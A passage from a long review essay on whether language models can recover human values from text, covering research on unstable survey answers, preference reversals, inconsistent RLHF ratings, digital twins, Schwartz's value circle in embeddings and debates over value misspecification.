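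It does follow that a better representation can't resolve a conflict between people. To do that, a learner needs a separate score for each person or group, so its data must show who gave each answer. Signed articles and forum accounts provide this information, but much text is anonymous or, like an encyclopaedia article, combines many writers' judgements. Separate scores also help only if each person's answers are stable enough for a score to describe them.

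## Studies of whether people's stated judgements reflect stable values

The proofs assume that each person has a fixed reward function or set of scores, even where no data could reveal it. Social scientists have tested versions of this assumption since the 1960s, mostly by checking whether people give the same answer when asked the same thing more than once. They use survey answers, ratings, choices and prices as stand-ins for a person's values.

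### Answers from people without an opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered at random. Converse estimated from congressional votes that about 90% of members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

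Converse found that he could predict people's answers in the third interview as well from the first interview as from the second. If people had been changing their minds, the first interview should have been the worse predictor. If 10% of people switched sides every two years, 90% would agree with their earlier answer after two years and 82% after four. He concluded that a hard core of people had fixed opinions and that the rest answered more or less at random. Researchers call these random answers *non-attitudes*. If 65% of people repeat their answer, the hard core is 30% of the population, because half of the other 70% match by luck. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electrical power, and somewhat less well for other questions.

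However, a population in which everyone has a weak view would fit the data about as well as Converse's model, in which most people have no view. Suppose each person leans towards one side and takes it 77% of the time, with equal numbers leaning each way. About 13 in 20 people would repeat their answer from one interview to another, however long the gap, and 47.5% would take the same side in all three interviews, exactly as in Converse's model. Even a fourth interview would barely separate the two, with 39% of people taking the same side every time in his model and 36% in the other.

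Converse had other evidence that people differ in how settled their views are. Respondents who had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard question on it. This also counts against the idea that the questions were simply too badly worded to answer. Across the whole sample, loyalty to a political party was far more stable than any policy opinion, and opinions about jobs and race were more stable than most opinions about foreign policy.

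### Preferences constructed during questioning

People can also give steady answers that contradict each other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

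The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it, but 73% of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. This is called a *preference reversal*. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people choosing between bets can compare them feature by feature and tend to go by the odds, while people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to account for the poor odds.

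Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Lichtenstein and Slovic show that, given the pattern of answers, the two possible kinds of reversal would be equally common if careless errors alone caused them. In fact, people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of the answers, and did the reverse in only 3.1%. In a version with real money and lengthy instructions, 6 of 14 students always made the predicted reversal and another 5 sometimes did. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same effect among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

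One especially consistent student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview transcript chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred to play, and buy the safe bet back for 400. He would then have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and 3 more did so after hearing about a cycle like this. The other 2 insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

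A learner would conclude that this student valued the safe bet more if it saw only his choices, and the opposite if it saw only his prices. But the bets in each pair were worth nearly the same, so his preference made little difference to how much he could expect to win. Nothing in the experiment suggests that he was unsure whether he would rather win 400 points or lose 100.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

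Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the data used in RLHF contain many answers of both sorts. They reanalysed two public datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers during conversations. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar requests that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings were at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 36% of the pairs were inconsistent. The figure for PRISM is unclear, because the main table gives 20% of 683 pairs and an appendix gives 55% of about 44,000 pairs at the same level of similarity.

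The clearest cases are 44 in PRISM where someone gave different ratings to identical answers to the same request. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people put together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The classification relied on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

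In PluriHarms, three pairs of requests seemed to ask for much the same thing in different words.

| Subject of both requests | Mean harm rating, first wording | Mean harm rating, second wording | Raters whose two ratings differ by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in a closed-source app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

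Many people rated the two app requests very differently, but these differences nearly cancelled out in the average. The differences for the two reactor requests didn't cancel out, and the average fell by 15 points. Averaging over more people removes inconsistencies that cancel out, but it doesn't remove a shift in the average. The two reactor requests may not be quite equivalent, though, since only the first mentions ignoring alarms.

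Ghafouri and colleagues base their main argument that inconsistency is directional on a different measure. They sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by how much that person's ratings varied within random groups containing the same number of requests. People with a low ratio, whom they regard as more consistent, tended to rate requests as more harmful. The correlation between the ratio and a person's average harm rating was −0.65, and the more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. If inconsistency were only random noise around shared judgements, the two halves should have had similar averages.

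But this ratio can be high even for someone who would repeat every rating exactly. For example, two people might rate five requests about self-harm and five harmless ones. A strict rater gives all the self-harm requests 90 and the others 10. A permissive rater gives 90 only to the two worst self-harm requests and 10 to everything else. The strict rater's ratio is 0 and the permissive rater's is about 1.7, although both are perfectly consistent. So some of the correlation may come from how the ratio is calculated. The shift in the reactor ratings is more direct evidence of a directional effect, but it comes from a single pair of requests.

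Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens when a developer removes the less consistent raters. They repeatedly drew five raters and called a request harmful if most of the five rated it above the midpoint. Their abstract reports that filtering reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by over 13 points, but their appendix shows smaller effects. Compared with using everyone, using only the more consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (about 11%), and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two. Similarly, 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6.

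Reversing even 11% of verdicts would matter to a developer deciding what a chatbot should refuse. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests, whose verdicts are easy to reverse, and using only a random half of the raters would presumably reverse some of them too. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that comparison, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a trained model.

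They still expect many simple comparisons, especially between a clearly better answer and a clearly worse one, to reflect stable preferences. Answers that change with context can also be partly informative. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts weakly prefers A, and a developer can reasonably train on that preference. Even by their own ratio, most raters varied less within themes than random grouping would predict.

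### Repeated judgements of easy and hard cases

Other studies deliberately repeated their questions, which makes them easier to interpret. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. The researchers shuffled the order of patients and features so that people would be less likely to recognise a repeated case.

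In the second study, which had 82 participants, people picked their own more frequent choice about 99% of the time or more, on average, in cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time in cases that divided people. Someone who picks one patient 86% of the time would give the same answer on two occasions only 76% of the time. But the same people weighed the same kinds of feature in both sorts of case, so they can't have been answering at random. The divisive cases were probably hard because the considerations were nearly balanced.

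Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people, who changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time. They also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. Each person's models differed more as the time between sessions grew. Pure noise wouldn't produce this pattern, which suggests that some people changed how they decided. Some came to rely on fewer features, while others' choices seemed to vary haphazardly. Keswani and colleagues point out that an aligned system should follow a considered change of mind but not one caused by fatigue, and that choices alone often don't show which has occurred.

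Asking people for their reasons can change their answers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about the same kind of decision, in which some participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants mattered when the interviewer asked them why. They may have discovered what they had valued all along or formed a view for the first time.

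Preferences between chatbot answers seem less stable than the kidney judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to their own questions and repeated the task three days later. They favoured the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The form allowed ties, so some of the changes may have been small moves to "about the same". By contrast, when people in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two answers were, their repeated ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, so people can apparently judge text consistently when the question is simple enough.

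Few researchers check whether annotators give the same answers when asked again. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language technology research, of which 56 reported this.

### How writing departs from what people value and do

If people's choices are unreliable, their written reasons might be better evidence of their values. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how far these reasons depend on the choice being explained. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and justified each choice. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One had chosen an answer that correctly linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, but after the swap praised the accuracy of an answer that called Lucifer a planet.

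The justifications people wrote after unnoticed swaps were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as much time, so a reader couldn't have used length or writing time to tell them apart. But some people who reported no swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so their original preference still influenced what they wrote. The participants were also judging unfamiliar text that they had little reason to care about. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, cited by Wu, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Written reasons are probably better evidence where the writer cares about the subject.

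People also edit what they say to avoid embarrassment, which researchers call *social desirability bias*. *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007), a review, concludes that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation. For example, 30% to 70% of people who test positive for cocaine or opiates deny having used drugs recently. People admit more when they fill in a form themselves than when an interviewer asks them. The review is about surveys. Most writing in training data has a larger audience than an interviewer, although some of it is anonymous.

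Attitudes that people report sincerely can be a poor guide to what they do. The meta-analysis *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's attitudes and their later behaviour, which means attitudes account for about 14% of the variation in behaviour. This doesn't show that the attitudes are false. Someone who wishes she could make herself exercise has a sincere attitude that doesn't predict her behaviour, but it may be a better guide to her values than what she does.

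A learner also has to account for what people leave out because everyone knows it. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, found that "murdered" appeared about 17 times as often as "exhaled" in a very large collection of text. They studied reports of events, but the same habit probably affects how people write about values. Few people write that they would rather not be in pain, while whole websites are devoted to arguments about contested values. A learner that treated frequency as a measure of importance would therefore underestimate the most widely shared values. Stories, complaints and medical advice fill part of this gap because they take such values for granted.

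The people who write are also a skewed sample. *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (Pew Research Center, 2019) found that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of the tweets by American adults. Converse noted that letters to the editor come from the minority who are engaged with an issue. For the question with the least stable answers in his study, that minority was under 20% of the electorate. Engaged people have the most stable opinions, so letters should contain few non-attitudes, but a learner would infer from them the values of the letter-writers. Giving more weight to writers from underrepresented groups would help only if they resembled the people in those groups who don't write.

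### Distorted, contextual and absent values

When someone's statements conflict, they may hold a value that their writing distorts, hold a value only in a particular context, or hold no value at all. A researcher needs to study the same person more than once to tell these apart.

| | Same question, same setting | Same question, different setting | Costly choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing distorts a value | Stable answers | Private answers agree with each other but differ from public ones | Match the private answers |
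| The value depends on context | Stable answers | Answers change predictably | Match answers given in the same setting |
| There is no value | Answers vary at random | Answers vary at random | Unrelated to the answers |

Denials of drug use fit the first row, because urine tests show that some people who deny using drugs have used them, and people admit to more use when they answer in private. The bets fit the second row, because the student's choices and prices were each consistent, but which bet the student favoured depended on whether the experimenter asked for a choice or a price. The ratings of a reply to "Hello" seem to fit the third.

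People who have values can also give random-looking answers when they find the options almost equally good. Researchers can check for this by making one option much better. If one patient would gain 20 more years of life from the kidney than the other, a person who had been torn should start answering consistently, while someone without a view would keep answering at random. Boerstler and colleagues found near-perfect stability in the easy cases, which suggests that most of their participants were torn in the hard ones. Converse's data don't allow the same check because his questions didn't vary how much was at stake.

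Stable answers aren't conclusive evidence of people's values either. People may remember what they said before, or they may distort their answers in the same way every time, like the stoic in the care home.

If a person's writing distorts a value, inferring that value requires a better model of how people write. If the value depends on context, no single score is correct, but a learner might still identify how the person's judgement changes with the setting, provided the text records the setting. If there is no value, any value the learner reports is false, and the best it can do is report that the person has no settled view. Private letters, public statements and a record of what the person did could together distinguish many of these cases, but few people leave all three.

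## Tests of how well language models recover human values from text

Language models are trained on letters, speeches and court files from a great many people, but usually on only a few fragments from each. They might therefore capture a lot about how people's values generally fit together but little about what a particular person values. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly using survey answers as a proxy for values.

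### Schwartz's circle of values

Each item in Schwartz's questionnaire describes an imaginary person, such as someone who thinks having a good time is important. Respondents rate how much they resemble that person, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A respondent's score for a value, in this case hedonism, is the average of three such answers.

Schwartz's theory is mainly about how the 19 values relate to each other. Some are hard to pursue together. For example, someone who insists on making their own decisions (self-direction) will probably enjoy novelty (stimulation) but dislike rules (conformity). The theory predicts that the values form a circle, with values that people tend to hold together next to each other and conflicting values far apart. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, which includes conformity and tradition. Self-enhancement, which includes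 power and achievement, lies opposite self-transcendence, which includes benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature).

To check this, researchers calculate how strongly the scores for each pair of values correlate across people. They then use *multidimensional scaling*, which turns the correlations into a map with similar values close together. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset with answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The samples weren't representative, but the values on the map form a rough circle in the predicted order.

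The circle shows which values go together, but not which ones people hold. Suppose everyone in a population reversed every answer, turning 6 into 1 and 5 into 2. The correlations and the circle would stay the same. Recovering the whole circle from text therefore wouldn't show whether people prize benevolence or despise it. A learner would also need to recover how people rank the values.

### Recovering the circle from embeddings

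An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2026) computed embeddings for the 57 items and analysed them as if they were survey data, treating the numbers in each item's list as respondents' answers to that item. Nobody answered the questionnaire, so any structure had to come from the wording of the items and what the model had learned about language.

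Earlier attempts with personality questionnaires had rarely produced negative correlations, which are necessary for a circle. The items in a questionnaire resemble each other in grammar and style, so their embeddings are all similar. Pellert and colleagues solved this by subtracting the average of the 57 embeddings from each one. Suppose two items have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the 10 represents what they share. Their similarity is 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites.

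Negative similarities alone are weak evidence, because the subtraction would produce them from random numbers too. With two items, the similarity is always −1. With 57 items, the adjusted lists add up to zero, so if they are equally long, the average similarity between different items must be −1/56. The useful evidence is which pairs become negative. The method isn't arbitrary, because value researchers routinely do the same calculation with respondents in place of positions in the list. They subtract each respondent's average rating from that person's scores because some people rate everything highly.

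For the best of five models, the similarities from the embeddings correlated at 0.74 with those from human answers across the 171 pairs of the 19 values, which accounts for 55% of the variation. The model's map of the values was also roughly circular. After Pellert and colleagues rotated it to fit the human map, the two agreed to a degree that researchers conventionally call fair. Some details differed. For example, stimulation was closer to hedonism in the model's map. Pellert and colleagues also tried the method on three personality questionnaires, but reported only that the correlations there covered a wider range, which the subtraction would tend to produce anyway.

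The three items for each value were slightly more consistent in the embeddings than in people's answers, with average scores of 0.77 and 0.70 on the usual measure of consistency. Embeddings represent similarity of meaning, and items for the same value tend to be similar in meaning, so the higher score doesn't make the embeddings a better measure of values.

Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire is freely available online and may have been in the training data. They don't consider this crucial, because they gave the models no hint of what they were looking for. But if a model has seen many documents that list the items under Schwartz's headings, its embeddings may group the items the same way even without a hint. Newly written items would be a better test, although even these may not be independent of the theory, because researchers usually validate them by checking that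 they correlate with established questionnaires, as *Value Portrait* (2025) does.

Earlier researchers looked for a single direction in embeddings rather than a circle. Freire and colleagues reported in 2024 that using the main axis of variation in an OpenAI embedding model identified the more pleasant of two everyday scenarios about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The finding is now mostly of historical interest, since current chatbots can answer such questions directly. Pleasantness is also close to what people report when they rate emotion words, and we can learn little from it about what they would give up pleasure for.

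### Whether one session resembles one person

Rozen and colleagues asked six language models to fill in the whole questionnaire in a single session and checked whether the answers fitted together as one person's would. They ran 300 sessions for each of five prompts, at two settings for how randomly the model picks its words. One prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. Three others asked the model to answer as someone with a particular name, occupation or life story. The fifth, called *value anchoring*, named one thing the imaginary person cares about, such as obeying all rules and laws.

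With value anchoring, the models ranked the values much as people do on average (rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85). Rozen and colleagues also measured how far each value's place on a model's map was from its place on the human map, with 0 for a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.23 with value anchoring and from 0.42 to 0.92 with the bare instructions, depending on the model. With the bare instructions, a 2023 version of GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, while people ranked it 16th, and ranked caring for people close to you 18th, while people ranked it first.

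The poor fit under the bare instructions is weak evidence that the model hadn't learned how values relate to each other. Correlations between values come from differences between people, and giving a model the same prompt 300 times does little to create such differences. Value anchoring supplied them because the researchers named each of the 19 values in turn. The model itself filled in the rest of each profile, giving high scores to the neighbours of the named value and lower scores to values further around the circle.

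The models had therefore learned which values people tend to hold together. Rozen and colleagues suggest that this knowledge may have emerged during training on ordinary text, or later when developers tuned the models with human feedback. The models could also have learned it from texts about Schwartz's theory, since the anchoring phrases came from another questionnaire based on the same 19 values. The first explanation would mean that ordinary writing reveals how values fit together, while the last would mean that the models learned this from psychologists who had worked it out from surveys.

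### The psycho-lexical assumption

Some psychologists look for values in vocabulary. They make the *psycho-lexical assumption* that people coin words for whatever matters to them, and that language therefore has words for all salient values. If this is true, a learner with enough text should at least have a complete list of candidate values.

Some evidence from personality research fits the assumption. Pellert and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which embeddings of personality words reproduced three of the five main factors that psychologists had found in human ratings of such words. But both the embeddings and the ratings were based on words, so neither could have revealed a trait that no word describes.

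*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models and finds five values: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Several match parts of Schwartz's circle. Across the models tested, risk-taking correlated at −0.78 with security and 0.60 with self-direction, and social responsibility correlated at 0.65 with benevolence. Rationality didn't correlate above 0.5 with any of Schwartz's values. This might mean that models differ from people, as the paper concludes, or that Schwartz's list is incomplete. The result doesn't show whether human language has words for everything people value.

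Even a complete vocabulary would solve only part of the problem. English has the words "comfort" and "dignity", so a learner can consider both as explanations of why the old man liked the care home. But the learner can't tell just from having the words how much each mattered to him.

### Simulating people from interviews

Researchers can test what a model learns about one person by giving it some of that person's words and checking whether it predicts their answers to other questions. Park, Zou and colleagues did this with 1,052 Americans in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI system interviewed each participant for about two hours on their life and their views on society, which produced an average of 6,491 words per person. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and answered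 them again two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model each participant's transcript and had it predict that person's answers.

In the original experiment, the model matched 69% of participants' answers to 177 questions, and participants matched 81% of their own answers when asked again. Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy for each participant by that participant's consistency and reported an average of 85%. In a revised version of the study, they used Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and added more baselines.

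| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic details such as age, gender and race | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's answers to other surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Always guessing the most common answer is 59.3% accurate, while people match their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Guessing therefore already reaches 75% of people's own consistency, so a ratio of 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The share of the gap between the two rates that each method closes is more informative. Demographic details close about 5% of it. The interview, which is a few thousand words long, closes half, and adding survey answers to the interview raises this to two-thirds.

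A learner can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Someone who gives one of two answers 90% of the time will repeat an earlier answer only 82% of the time, but a learner that always predicted her usual answer would be right 90% of the time. The remaining gap may therefore be larger than the table suggests.

The model seems to have relied mostly on facts in the interviews. The transcripts contained the answers to about one question in ten, and information from which to infer the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removed the person's style of speaking, barely reduced accuracy (68.7%). Removing 80% of the transcript at random reduced it only to 67.1%. Many of these inferences are about participants'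 circumstances, so overall survey accuracy overstates how much the model learned about their values.

Participants also played five games with real money, such as the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice was off by 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 between sessions. Simulations given interviews or survey answers did no better than those given demographic details. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values translate into behaviour when there are incentives.

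A model trained on participants' answers did better on the games, with an error of 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. This can work because the median answer, which can differ from the average, minimises this kind of error. A model can therefore have the lowest error without predicting how people differ.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a model given extensive information about a real person. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to several hundred questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They tested the twins on 17 tasks they had held back, mostly well-known experiments on biases in judgement. The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so random guessing scored 59.2%. The twins scored 71.7%, and people repeating the tasks scored 81.7%.

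Some of the errors were large and all in the same direction. In one task, about 45% of people refused a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk, but only 4% of the twins did. About 45% of people supported increased deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. Both questions concern contested values, and the twins' answers seem to reflect the underlying model more than the people it was imitating.

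These results don't show how much the hundreds of answers contributed, because they include no comparison with simpler descriptions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or views on hiring by algorithm.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
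|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (the model's own guess) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The extra answers did not significantly change accuracy compared with demographic facts alone, but they raised the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two people of the same age and background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

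A correlation of about 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the differences between people. Other models and settings didn't help much, and the best combination reached 0.23. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, which they count as a distortion. It is a distortion if the aim is to imitate a population, but not necessarily a mistake about individuals, because best guesses about uncertain quantities should stay closer to the average than the true values do.

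Park and colleagues' much better results partly reflect a different kind of test. Their original correlations compared answers across questions for each person. If nearly everyone rates honesty highly and cruelty low, a generic answer correlates well with each person's answers without distinguishing any two people. Their survey also covered subjects closer to what participants had talked about. The revised study, however, tested directly whether the simulations captured anything specific to the person. Simulations given interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation of nobody in particular 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographic details agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time. A model can therefore learn something specific about a person from detailed text, at least on subjects related to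 the text.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested separately whether the twins predicted average effects and whether they predicted differences between individuals. They used 12 of Toubia and colleagues' experiments, in which different people had seen different versions of a question. For each version, they subtracted the average answer and measured how well the twins predicted who was above or below it. The median correlation was 0.028. In the framing experiment, which tests whether people choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or losses, the twins showed an effect of 0.94 standard deviations, close to the human effect of 0.76. But the correlation within each version was only 0.003, so the twins' answers barely predicted which people were more inclined to take the risk.

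Most of these experiments aren't obviously related to the personal information the twins received, and a single answer to such a question is noisy. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, where party membership clearly matters. Even in that study, newer models and richer descriptions didn't reliably make the twins' answers better substitutes for human ones.

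These twins mostly learned from questionnaires. Studies that use people's ordinary writing test more directly what text reveals, and their results are mixed. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict personality scores from a person's text. Many models predicted scores close to the population average, which keeps the average error low because most people score near it. GPT-4 improved on such predictions most clearly, but only for some traits.

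*AI and My Values* comes closest to a direct test. Twenty people texted a chatbot about their daily lives for a month, and a model then filled in Schwartz's questionnaire on their behalf. Its predictions agreed moderately with their own answers, but it tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Participants complained that it gave too much weight to whatever they happened to mention. It also made errors about values the chats had never covered. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Their conviction is weak evidence that it can, because people in Wu's experiment readily justified choices they hadn't made.

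### From predicted answers to values

A model that predicted all of someone's survey answers would have learned how that person answers surveys, but the theorems about planners and reward functions imply that several accounts of the person's values could fit those answers equally well. A perfect digital twin of the stoic in the care home would understate his comfort in every retest, just as he does, even if nothing in the model represented how comfortable he really was.

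Peng and colleagues found some evidence that this is a problem in practice. The twins' answers correlated less with people's answers on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and the twins seemed more likely than people to give that answer. Tests with real stakes can expose such gaps, and the money games are the best available example. Interviews brought no gain in those games, which is a reason for doubt, but five short games are a narrow sample of what people do.

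Models may also do well on these tests by reproducing published findings from their training data. Peng and colleagues found that the twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. The model had probably been trained on reports of the classic result. Memorising such reports can produce the right average effect, and memorising theory could produce the right circle of values. Differences between participants are harder to reproduce this way, because their individual answers weren't published when the model was trained. The results about individuals are therefore harder to explain by memorisation, though they are weaker than those about populations.

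### What correct moral judgements show

Chatbots also answer ordinary moral questions much as people do. In his 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argues that this makes one part of alignment look easier than some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had written there about how hard it is to specify what people want. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, you ask a genie to get your mother out of a building, and it throws her out. GPT-4 could clearly identify this as the wrong way to carry out the request.

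According to Barnett, MIRI researchers reply that they never doubted an advanced AI would understand human values. They expected it to be hard to make the AI care about those values. Barnett accepts this, but says they had also emphasised how hard it would be to write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. He thinks GPT-4 came close to being such a function, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a judgement nearly as reliable as an average person's.

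Critics in the discussion of the essay didn't dispute that GPT-4 had good common sense. One argued that the hard part is singling out something that would still be worth having if a powerful system pursued it to the limit, not working out that you should call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He thought subtle flaws in a model's picture of how people reflect could compound into very different outcomes. Another agreed that GPT-4 was "pretty good" but thought the necessary standard was much higher. Barnett expected models to match human judgement soon and asked whether his critics doubted it.

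Whether human-level judgement is enough depends on how a system uses it. Suppose a model approves one in every 1,000 bad plans. If people show it ten plans a day, it will seldom mislead them. If a system searches through a million plans of which only ten are good, the model will approve about 1,000 bad ones along with the good ones, so about 99% of the approved plans will be bad. An average person would fail in the same way, so Barnett's comparison with people and his critics' warning about the danger can both be right.

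Barnett's evidence on identification is fairly strong within its range. It shows that a learner can work out from text alone the verdicts most people would give on familiar cases. Many accounts of the underlying values may fit those verdicts, but this does no harm as long as they give the same verdicts on the cases that come up. Researchers can also test variations on a case. Given that people approve of the old man's move, a model can predict what they would think after the staff cuts, and researchers can check the prediction by asking people. They can't do this for situations that nobody has yet considered carefully, where the accounts are most likely to diverge.

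A model can learn what people value without acting on it. Rozen and colleagues' models could answer as someone devoted to protecting nature or as someone devoted to obeying rules, and a few words in the prompt determined which profile they followed. A system that learned people's values and ignored them would be dangerous, but it would still show that the text contained enough information to learn them.

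## Tests of what is learned about the body and the senses from words alone

Much of what people value depends on their bodies. The old man's comfort in the care home depends on whether his back hurts, whether he is warm enough and whether dinner comes before he gets hungry. A *text-only model*, a language model trained without images, sound or action, has encountered backache and hunger only as words. It lacks *grounding*, the connection of a word to perception, action or feeling. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model can understand what it reads, but researchers can test whether it knows what people would say about their senses and their bodies.

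A learner's knowledge about bodies is part of its behavioural model, and it needs this knowledge even if its only task is to interpret what people write. Suppose a woman's letters mention that she has stopped visiting her sister, who lives on the fourth floor. A reader who considers that she may have sore knees will judge her affection for her sister differently from a reader who doesn't.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

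*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares models' ratings of words with two large collections of human ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how good or bad, how exciting and how easy to picture they are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The sixth sense is *interoception*, the perception of the body's internal state, such as hunger or a racing heart. The Lancaster scales are *sensorimotor*, meaning they concern the senses and bodily movement. Xu and colleagues treated seven of the Glasgow scales as non-sensorimotor. The two collections share 4,442 words.

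The four models, from 2023 or shortly after, received almost the same instructions as people. When asked how strongly they experienced a word, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience it. The models were therefore predicting what people report about their own experience, which is the right task for finding out what text reveals about people.

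Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as closely as another person did. They counted a match if they found no evidence that the model agreed less closely.

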